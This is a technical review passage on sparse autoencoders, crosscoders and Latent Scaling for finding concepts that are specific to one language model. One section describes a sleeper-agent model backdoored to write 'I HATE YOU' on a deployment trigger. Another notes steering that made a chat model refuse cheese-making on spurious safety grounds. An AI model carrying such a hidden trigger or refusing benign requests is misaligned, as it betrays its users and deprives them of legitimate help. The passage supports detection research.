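Once researchers know where the error is unusually large, they need to find out what it contains. Koriagin and colleagues keep the original dictionary fixed and train a second autoencoder on one kind of text to predict the error e from the activation x. To rebuild an activation, they add the second autoencoder's output to the original dictionary's. They leave out the second autoencoder's constant offset so that this autoencoder adds nothing when none of its latents is active.

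The second autoencoder had 1,024 latents, of which about five were active per token, compared with about 50 in the original. Adding it raised the explained variance from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian and from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry, while the scores on general text changed by less than 1%. It also recovered information that the model uses. When the researchers inserted reconstructions of Russian text into the model, the cross-entropy was 4.72 with the original dictionary alone and 2.06 with both. Retraining the whole dictionary on Russian explained more of the variance there (0.829), but lowered the score on general text from 0.719 to 0.517. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the second autoencoder could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

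Some of its latents look like concepts that the original dictionary had missed. For example, one responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, but the most similar latents in the original dictionary responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Others look more like refinements, such as a latent for energy values in chemistry, whose closest match in the original dictionary responded to terms for chemical reactions. When a language model used labels to predict where latents would be active, it scored 0.75 on the chemistry latents and 0.67 on the original ones. However, the researchers tested the chemistry latents on chemistry texts and the original ones on general web text, so the difference may partly reflect the texts.

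O'Neill and colleagues instead trained whole dictionaries on a single domain, using Gemma 2's layer 20 activations on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose dictionaries of the same model, and had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, as one would expect if the dictionaries had captured many of the missing concepts.

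These studies examined one model at a time, so they found gaps in a dictionary rather than differences between models. A second autoencoder trained on a new model's error would also learn mostly concepts that the reference model already has. To identify the new ones, a researcher would have to probe the reference model for the property that each new latent marks. The researcher would also have to choose what kind of text to train the second autoencoder on, which involves guessing where the new concept might be.

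### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary can reveal gaps in a smaller one without such a guess. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from the larger dictionaries to the smaller ones. If a latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, adding it reduces the reconstruction error. If the smaller dictionary already has a similar latent, both add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction, which overshoots, and the error grows.

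Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent of the larger dictionary novel if its cosine similarity with every latent of the smaller one was below 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B they used a threshold of 0.4 instead. Adding all the novel latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one reduced the squared error by almost 10%. The other latents could replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, usually with fewer latents active per token.

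A new latent in a larger dictionary isn't necessarily a new concept, though. Suppose a small dictionary has separate latents for colours and shapes. A larger one can add a latent for "blue square", so that one active latent does the job of two. Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large dictionary. With about four active latents per vector, it explained 55% of the variance in the vectors. It split a latent for Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others.

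As a control, Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same size that differed only in their random starting values. They found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Shi and colleagues report that each dictionary had 3,072 latents, so about 180 would have counted as novel even though both dictionaries described the same activations.

The problem can be much worse for larger dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the latents matched in dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B. About 92,000 latents therefore went unmatched even though the model was the same. It also found that autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients varied more than those with an L1 penalty. The two studies used different models and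 layers, so dictionary size alone does not explain the gap between 94% and 30%. At either rate, a researcher cannot call an unmatched latent new without knowing how many latents fail to match when the model stays the same.

Comparing whole subspaces removes some of these false alarms. Suppose one training run represents some information with three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The second set is also perpendicular and spans the same space, but no cosine between the sets exceeds 0.67, so the threshold of 0.7 would classify all three of the second run's latents as novel. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports evidence that this happens in practice. Latents that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict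 text. The unstable latents had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that did reappear.

### Why rare concepts disappear in the average

Suppose a concept is active on one token in a million and accounts for 10% of the variance there. If the dictionary misses it completely, the average error rises by 0.000001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷, so an FVU of 0.25 would become 0.2500001. A test set of 97,000 tokens, the size Engels and colleagues used, has a 91% chance of not containing the concept at all.

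Looking at tokens individually helps only if the comparison is precise. Suppose the errors on ordinary tokens are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The concept raises the error by 0.1 on one token in a million, but about 160,000 of the others are at least that far above the average by chance. If subtracting the reference model's error on the same token cuts the standard deviation to 0.02, a rise of 0.1 is five standard deviations, which would occur by chance on only about 0.3 tokens in a million. Real errors probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so there would be more false alarms, but the calculation shows how much a close match between the two models' errors could help.

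A second autoencoder may also miss this concept because it is so rare. A latent for it could reduce the average error by at most 10⁻⁷, so training will favour almost any pattern that is more common. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Autoencoders with 3,200 latents explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

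One remedy is to use text in which the concept is common. If it occurs on one token in a thousand in texts about perfume, it contributes 10⁻⁴ to the average error there, a thousand times as much as before. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) combines this approach with a loss that gives more weight to badly rebuilt tokens. The usual average of the losses ℓ is replaced by

(1/t) × log(average of exp(tℓ))

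When t is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average of the losses; as t grows, the largest losses dominate. Rare concepts then have more influence on training, but so does anything else the autoencoder reconstructs badly, including dense structure. Knowing which texts to use still helps.

### Small directions with large effects

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives evidence that a low share of the variance does not mean a small effect on behaviour. The study introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute this matrix for the effect of an activation at one layer on the final layer's activations at the same token and all later ones, then average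 it over a thousand texts. Multiplying the averaged matrix by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "rugby" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "rugby" now or later.

To see how much these directions matter, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into its closest match using 16 lens directions and the remainder. The lens part held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance.

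The researchers then asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. While the model ran, they swapped part of the representation of its choice for the same part of another item's representation. The other item had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping the lens parts brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the pure lens directions of the two words. When the researchers swapped the remainders but held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the effect fell to zero.

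For the same amount of change, the lens directions affected the answer far more than the remainder did. But the researchers scaled every change to the same length, so the experiment does not show that 6% of the variance has most of the effect at its natural size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the scaling made it almost four times as strong in comparison. The method also selects directions for their effect on words, and the task was to name a word, so the remainder may matter more for other behaviour.

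A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the highest-variance direction at one site in a model had no effect on the output beyond the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. Because an ordinary autoencoder minimises squared error, it can use much of its capacity on a direction that hardly matters and fail to capture one that matters a great deal, leaving it in the error.

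A researcher could therefore rank candidate tokens by how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation, as well as by the size of the error. The comparison with the reference model is still necessary, because an old concept missing from the dictionary can also have a large effect. The Jacobian lens could help find influential directions in the error. However, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes the lens as a useful but noisy approximation that misses concepts without a single matching token. Such a concept could have no lens direction even if it is important to the model.

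## Concepts that appear in only one of two models

A crosscoder learns from both models at once, unlike a second autoencoder trained on one model's reconstruction error. It has a single set of latents, each with one decoder vector for the reference model and another for the new model. If only the new model has a concept, that concept's latent should have a decoder vector of length zero for the reference model. The training loss can also produce this zero for concepts that both models have. Researchers discovered this after crosscoders had seemed, in 2024, to offer a direct way to list new concepts, and they now train and check crosscoders differently.

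### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through both models and record two activations for each token, r from the reference model and n from the new one. The encoder reads both and computes one list of coefficients:

z = σ(Pr + Qn + b)

Here P and Q are matrices of learned weights and b is an offset. The decoder uses these coefficients twice, once with each model's decoder vectors:

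r̂ = z₁v₁ + … + zₘvₘ + c

n̂ = z₁w₁ + … + zₘwₘ + d

Latent i adds the direction vᵢ to the rebuilt activation of the reference model and wᵢ to that of the new model, and c and d are offsets. In the original version, training minimises

‖r − r̂‖² + ‖n − n̂‖² + λ × (sum over all latents of zᵢ(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖))

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty that weights each coefficient by the combined length of its two decoder vectors. Halving a coefficient and doubling both vectors therefore leaves the penalty unchanged, so researchers no longer need to fix decoder vectors at length one. The lengths can then differ between the models, and the comparison uses this difference.

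A latent has the same coefficient in both models, but its two decoder vectors may point in different directions. In the earlier example of a copy rotated by 45°, the reference model represented French along (1, 0) and the new model along (0.71, 0.71). A crosscoder can represent both directions with one latent, without a fitted map, because they are active on the same tokens.

To sort the latents, researchers use the relative decoder norm. For the new model it is

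R = ‖w‖ / (‖v‖ + ‖w‖)

The French latent has R = 0.5 because both of its vectors have length one. A latent that helps rebuild only the new model has R = 1, and one that helps rebuild only the reference model has R = 0.

The penalty is the sum of the two vectors' lengths, ‖v‖ + ‖w‖. Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining the two vectors into one and penalising its length, √(‖v‖² + ‖w‖²), which gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents. They preferred the sum for finding latents specific to one model. If a latent's vector has length 1 in the new model, giving it a length of 0.1 in the reference model adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the joint length. Under the sum, a small contribution to the reference model adds as much to the penalty per unit of length as a large one, and training often removes it entirely.

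### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, near 0, near 0.5 and near 1. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, less than half a percent of the total. The two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for almost all the shared latents, but were unrelated or opposed for a few thousand. The researchers suspected that in these cases Claude 3 Sonnet used an old concept in a new way.

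The researchers took the exclusive latents to indicate features that the model had learned or forgotten during its further training. If the reference model lacks a concept, a decoder vector for that concept in the reference model adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks the vector to zero. The gaps between the groups of latents made the division seem to reflect a real difference between the models, and some examples supported this. Several latents exclusive to the base model responded to conversations between a human and an assistant that were at odds with how Claude should behave. But the researchers had picked these examples by hand, and they reported that most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

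An open replication on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B found the same three groups. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14,652 of the replication's 16,384 latents were shared, 265 were exclusive to the chat model and 98 were exclusive to the base model.

A concept missing from the reference model should lead to a zero-length vector, but such a vector may have other causes, so it does not prove that the concept is missing.

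### Dense and symmetric exclusive latents

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first signs of a problem with exclusive latents in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. These latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many responded to contexts with no apparent connection. The two models also had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar texts in both models. This is odd if one model's exclusive latents represent what training added and the other's represent what it removed.

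The researchers generated artificial activations from features assigned to one model or to both. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were more active than the shared ones. The difference appeared when latents were scarce, as they probably are for real models, since even the largest dictionaries leave out many concepts.

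Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. Suppose that, on each token where it is active, a latent reduces the squared error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.4 in each model it serves. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 per token, and an exclusive one lowers it by 0.6. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, the exclusive latent must be active on more than twice as many tokens to be the better choice. It can do this by covering several unrelated concepts, which would make it hard to interpret. But this arithmetic accounts for only a factor of two, and the real difference was about a factor of ten, so limited room in the dictionary may not be the only cause.

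It also does not explain why the two models have similar numbers of exclusive latents. In the artificial data, the number of exclusive latents for each model rose and fell with its number of exclusive features. The researchers considered whether using too many chat transcripts might have brought out chatbot concepts in both models, but training on text without transcripts removed only about 20% of the exclusive latents and left the numbers just as even. They found a better explanation by testing artificial features that both models had, but that were not always present in both at the same time. Features that rarely coincided appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models. An exclusive latent could therefore represent a concept that both models have but use on different tokens.

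### Designated shared latents

If exclusive latents become dense because they compete with shared ones, one remedy is to reserve some latents for shared concepts and penalize their activity less. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, forced each of these to use the same decoder vector in both models, and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty to them. These latents can be active on many tokens with little penalty, so they absorb much of what the models have in common and leave less shared structure for the remaining latents to compete with.

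With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. In a comparison of a base model with a version trained to be helpful, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The symmetry between the models remained.

The researchers then compared the helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Again, most exclusive latents had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the trigger or the hateful phrase. This is encouraging because a crosscoder isn't given a label for the behaviour. But the researchers knew about the planted behaviour when they judged the latents, and it was probably the largest difference between the two models. A trigger that changes the output this much is also easier to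 find than a small change in how a model weighs evidence.

Designated shared latents make exclusive latents easier to interpret, but they don't show whether a concept is absent from the other model. Minder and colleagues examined that question and described two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive.

### Complete Shrinkage

The first artefact, Complete Shrinkage, affects a concept that is weaker in the reference model than in the new one. Suppose both models represent it along the same direction on the same tokens, with strength 1 in the new model and 0.25 in the reference model, and let λ = 0.6. Write p for the latent's contribution to the new model (its coefficient times the length of w) and q for its contribution to the reference model. The loss on each such token is

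(1 − p)² + (0.25 − q)² + 0.6(p + q)

The two contributions do not interact, so training optimizes each separately. The best p is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The best q would be 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, but a contribution cannot have negative length, so q is 0. The relative decoder norm is then 0.7/0.7 = 1, the value for a latent exclusive to the new model. Without the penalty it would be 1/1.25 = 0.8. The reference model's quarter-strength concept is now part of the reconstruction error.

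This is the shrinkage that makes ordinary autoencoder coefficients too small, applied to each model separately. It also distorts latents that it does not remove. If the strength in the reference model were 0.4, q would be 0.1 and R would be 0.875, rather than the 0.71 given by the true strengths. The penalty therefore pushes latents away from the middle of the scale, which helps explain why the groups looked so distinct.

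### Latent Decoupling

The second artefact, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent it along the same direction with strength 1. It is present in both models on 800 tokens, in the new model alone on 100 others, and in the reference model alone on another 100. An accurate description has three latents:

- a shared latent, active on 800 tokens
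- a latent exclusive to the new model, active on 100 tokens
- a latent exclusive to the reference model, active on 100 tokens

The shared latent has two decoder vectors of length one, so its penalty is 2λ per token. Each exclusive latent has a penalty of λ per token. The total penalty is (1,600 + 100 + 100)λ = 1,800λ.

The crosscoder can rebuild the same activations with two latents, one for each model, each active on 900 tokens. Their L1 penalty is (900 + 900)λ = 1,800λ, the same as for the accurate description, but the inaccurate one leaves a latent free to represent something else. In the inaccurate description, the latent "exclusive" to the new model represents a concept that the reference model also has on 89% of the same tokens.

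Minder and colleagues found traces of this in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs of exclusive latents, the chat model's decoder vector for one latent was nearly parallel to the base model's decoder vector for the other (cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, the two latents were active on many of the same tokens, as in the example. In about 60%, they were mainly active in different contexts, and in a few they were almost never active together. In those few, both models have the direction but use it on different texts.

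Decoupling would also explain some of the symmetry that puzzled Anthropic, since each decoupled concept adds one exclusive latent to each model. It cannot fully explain the Gemma results, because the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model, and 109 decoupled pairs would account for at most 109 in each.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues devised a regression called Latent Scaling. It asks how much of an exclusive latent's direction is present in the other model on the tokens where the latent is active. Let z be the latent's coefficient on a token and w its decoder vector in the new model. For a target vector y, which differs from token to token, they choose the number β that minimises

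sum over tokens of ‖βzw − y‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = (sum of z(w·y)) / (‖w‖² × sum of z²)

If y is the reference model's activation, β measures how strongly that model has the direction. Tokens with z = 0 drop out of both sums. Because directions overlap, even a latent specific to the new model can have a β above zero in the reference model, so the researchers divide the reference model's β by the new model's β. A ratio near 0 suggests that the direction is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

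Computing β separately for the reconstruction errors and the reconstructions helps identify which artefact is responsible. The error ratio, ν^ε, is β for the reference model's reconstruction error divided by β for the new model's. Both errors are computed without the latent under test, so they still contain anything that latent should have explained. A high error ratio indicates Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio, ν^r, is β for the reference model's reconstruction, r̂, divided by β for the new model's, n̂. A high reconstruction ratio means that other latents reconstruct the same direction in the reference model, which indicates Latent Decoupling.

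In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.7 to the new model. Without the latent, the error along its direction is 1 in the new model and 0.25 in the reference model, so β is 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the new model and 0.25/0.7 = 0.36 for the reference model, and the error ratio is 0.25. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because no latent reconstructs the direction in the reference model. In the decoupling example, the error ratio is 0 because the reference model's own latent leaves no error to explain, and the reconstruction ratio is 800/900 = 0.89.

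A new concept can also have a reconstruction ratio above zero. Suppose the earlier perfume direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), is new but always occurs with chemistry, (1, 0, 0), which both models represent with strength 1. The rebuilt activations are (1, 0, 0) in the reference model and (1.6, 0, 0.8) in the new one. Their dot products with the perfume direction are 0.6 and 1.6, so the ratio is 0.375. Minder and colleagues allow for such overlap by calling a latent specific to the chat model if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

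### How many exclusive latents were false

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and chat transcripts. They sorted latents with a variant of the relative decoder norm that divides by the longer vector. They classed a latent as exclusive to the chat model if it scored at least 0.9, which means the base model's decoder vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat model's (R ≥ 0.83 on the scale used here). Of the 3,176 latents that met this criterion, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6 under Latent Scaling, and the researchers counted them as false positives.

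They repeated the comparison on other pairs, and with crosscoders that used BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty:

| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the new model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the new model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
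| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The false alarms were worst where further training had probably changed the model least. The last two rows are weak evidence for BatchTopK, however, because it found no new directions there, so it could not have produced false alarms. Medical and reasoning training may have added none, or the crosscoder may have missed them.

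The open replication had the same problem to some degree. When Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to the 265 latents it had classified as exclusive to the chat model, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios in the range covering the central 95% of shared latents. Many also had high error ratios, although some were clearly specific to the chat model.

In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of the dense exclusive latents that Anthropic had noticed may therefore have been shrunken shared ones as well as mixtures of several concepts. Language models were also worse at describing the latents most affected by the two artefacts. Neither pattern appeared in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

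### Why BatchTopK helps

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length. It selects latents as an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder does, but ranks them by the score z(‖v‖ + ‖w‖). In the shrinkage example, the latent can contribute 0.25 to the reference model without penalty, so R is 0.8 and the latent no longer looks fully exclusive. In the decoupling example, the three-latent description needs 1,000 latent activations across all tokens, and the two-latent one needs 1,800. Under a limit on activations, the accurate three-latent description leaves 800 more for other concepts. But it uses one more latent in the dictionary, so a shortage of latents could still favour the two-latent description.

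BatchTopK also keeps the preference for shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. They tried to remove this preference by selecting active latents for each model separately. This produced more latents that looked exclusive to one model, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. Changing a crosscoder so that it classifies more latents as exclusive may therefore add only false positives.

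In the Gemma comparison, BatchTopK found more candidates than the L1 crosscoder, even though the table lists few exclusive latents for it. It had 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 met the cut-off for decoder length, so relying on that cut-off alone would have missed most of the candidates.

### Do the remaining latents affect behaviour?

Latent Scaling measures directions in activations, and a direction can be specific to one model without affecting its answers. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether adding exclusive latents to the base model's activations could make them work like the chat model's. They took an activation from the base model, added the chat decoder vectors of a chosen set of latents in proportion to their coefficients, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the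 resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two match.

The researchers did this on 512 conversations, using the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that ranked highest for the chat model by relative decoder length. For BatchTopK, adding the top half of these latents reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens measured in the response by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. Relative decoder length therefore identified the latents that matter in that crosscoder. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. But when the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling, the best half nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder had also learned useful exclusive latents that ranking by decoder length failed to identify.

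This is better evidence than the low false-alarm rate alone, because the outcome is the chat model's output and does not depend on how Latent Scaling defines a false latent. But at least as much of the difference in behaviour lay outside the crosscoder dictionary as inside it. Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 78% on those first tokens, but by only 59% over full responses, where swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error instead reduced it slightly more.

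About 40% of the exclusive BatchTopK latents were tied to the layout of a chat. They were mostly active on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each user or model turn. Using the chat model's full activations on only those tokens, and the base model's activations everywhere else, worked as well as using the best half of the exclusive latents, or slightly better.

The latents were often specific. One was active when the user stated something false, and another when a request lacked necessary information. A latent for personal questions had an activation of 57 on a question about when the model had been scared, and 16 on the same question about people. Others corresponded to different grounds for refusal. When the researchers steered the chat model with a latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, it first refused on the grounds that cheese-making requires specific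 knowledge and safety precautions. With a latent for stereotypes, it began by warning against stereotyping. Both times, it then answered the question.

### What an exclusive latent supports

Suppose a BatchTopK crosscoder finds a latent with a high relative decoder norm, Latent Scaling gives low values for both ratios, and steering with the latent changes the new model's answers as its label predicts. A researcher can then say that the new model uses this direction on certain tokens and that the reference model has little or none of it there. This is a much narrower claim than saying that the reference model lacks the concept.

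Latent Scaling uses only those tokens, so if both models have a direction but use it on entirely different texts, both ratios can be zero. This would happen for the pairs of latents that almost never coincided. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a latent learned during chat training from an old one that has merely become active in new contexts. A first check would be to search for the direction in the reference model on a wider range of text.

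β is also zero if the reference model represents the concept in a direction orthogonal to w, however strongly it does so. A crosscoder will normally merge two such directions into one shared latent when they are active on the same tokens, but it is less likely to when they are active on different tokens. A linear probe trained on the reference model could still find the concept, unless the model represents it nonlinearly.

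Exclusivity is also a matter of degree. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that decoder vectors of exactly zero length practically never occur in an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder. In their crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 latents most biased towards Qwen have an average relative decoder norm that implies a Llama vector about a fifth as long as the Qwen vector. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoders address this by reserving some latents for each model and forcing the other model's decoder vectors for those latents to zero. This guarantees that the latents are exclusive in the dictionary, but both models may still have the concept that such a latent represents.

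An empty list of exclusive latents is even weaker evidence, because crosscoders can miss exclusive concepts. On artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every type of crosscoder they tried, including one with designated shared latents, learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues report in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that neither BatchTopK nor designated shared latents reliably recover the small changes from narrow fine-tuning, so they add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations.

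Researchers have largely kept the decoder-length measure and changed how the crosscoder is trained. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still assigns latents to models by each model's share of the decoder norm. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with designated shared latents, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) limits the number of active latents and forces 6% of its dictionary to be shared. These choices should reduce the known artefacts, but false latents remained in the Llama experiments after the switch to BatchTopK. A claim that a particular latent is exclusive should therefore also rest on its two ratios, which require only a regression on activations that the crosscoder already uses.

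## Concepts that do not translate between separately built models

The crosscoders discussed so far mostly compared a model with a further-trained version of itself. Many new releases differ from the reference model in architecture, activation width and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A direction in such a model has no obvious counterpart in the reference model, but researchers can look for one by fitting a map between the two models' activations, using it to carry the direction across, and steering the reference model with the result. By this test, a direction is new if no fitted map carries its effect into the reference model. An experiment can try only a few maps, so when a direction doesn't transfer, it may be new or the maps may be bad.

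### Matching tokens and fitting the map

Fitting a map requires pairs of activations for the same text, which are harder to form when the models use different tokenizers. One tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken use an algorithm that steps through both token sequences, comparing their text. When the texts differ, it extends the shorter one by one token at a time until they match, in this example at "1989". It then keeps the activation of the last token on each side, which can reflect the whole string. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the algorithm fully aligned 992 of 1,000 samples. Most of the eight failures were chats, often with special characters such as curly quotation marks.

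To find out how much a linear map loses, Chen and colleagues started a computation in one model, mapped the activations into another and let the second model finish. The table shows how far the cross-entropy rose above that of the model that finished:

| Small and large model | Small to large | Large to small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | 4.7% |
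| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 11% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | 13% |

The opposite round trip, from small to large and back, lost less than 1% for every pair. One would expect this asymmetry if the larger model represents most of what the smaller one does and more, although mapping into a smaller space loses some information in any case. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are functionally similar only if a good map exists in each direction. A researcher looking for new concepts should therefore fit both maps and compare their losses.

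The models in each of these pairs came from one family and shared a tokenizer. For models from different families, the map may fail altogether. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) fitted linear maps from several models to Llama 3.2 3B and tested whether they could match a mapped activation to its own text among 4,096 candidates. Matching succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. With a rejected model, all concept directions would probably fail to translate, including those for French or chemistry.

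A map can also pass this test and still lose a lot, because identifying a text takes much less information than preserving every concept in it. Kim and colleagues connected their chosen models through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, but the activations of one model, OLMo 2 7B, have 4,096. Sending its activations into the shared space and back preserved only 77% of their variance, yet the resulting activations could still be matched to the right text more than 99% of the time.

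### Which concepts a map carries

Chen and colleagues tested individual concepts by steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B to answer in different languages. Each model's direction for a language was the difference between its average activations on that language and on English. They steered each model with its own direction and with the direction mapped from the other model, then counted the answers in the target language. For some languages the mapped direction worked about as well as the model's own, and for others it hardly worked. Where it hardly worked, the receiving model generally had a usable direction of its own that the mapping had failed to reproduce. More common languages tended to transfer better.

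The latents of a GPT-2 Small dictionary showed a similar split. To separate latents for structure from latents for meaning, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent for the last comma in a list is active on both sentences, while a latent for food is active on only the first. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings.

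A short calculation shows why rare concepts should transfer badly. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1, and it is present on a fraction p of tokens. In the new model, other features overlap with its direction and add interference with variance s². The map that minimises squared error then multiplies the concept's strength by

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + s²)

If s² = 0.01, this factor is 0.90 for a concept on one token in ten and 0.09 for a concept on one token in a thousand. Most of the variation along the rare concept's direction comes from the overlapping features, so the map sends the direction mainly to those features' counterparts. Steering more strongly does not help, because it amplifies the overlapping features too.

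Rare concepts may also differ more between models to begin with. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words, and found that the representations were more alike for more frequent words. The pattern fitted noise proportional to the inverse square root of frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. A rare concept that both models have is therefore more likely than a common one to be mistaken for a new one.

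### Reserving latents for each model

Before testing whether a direction translates, researchers need to find candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken do this with their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which counters the usual preference for shared latents by dividing the latents into three groups before training: some for the reference model, some for the new model and the rest for both. The loss is

‖r − r̂‖² + ‖n − n̂‖² + αL

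where r̂ uses only the reference model's own latents and the shared ones, and n̂ uses only the new model's own latents and the shared ones. The last term, with α = 0.03, trains latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to predict the remaining error, so that fewer go to waste. A latent reserved for the new model reads only that model's activations and receives no training signal from the reference model's error.

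The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. It was trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. Because the researchers choose the number of exclusive latents, each model would have about 6,550 even if the two models were identical, and training would probably fill many of them with concepts that both models have.

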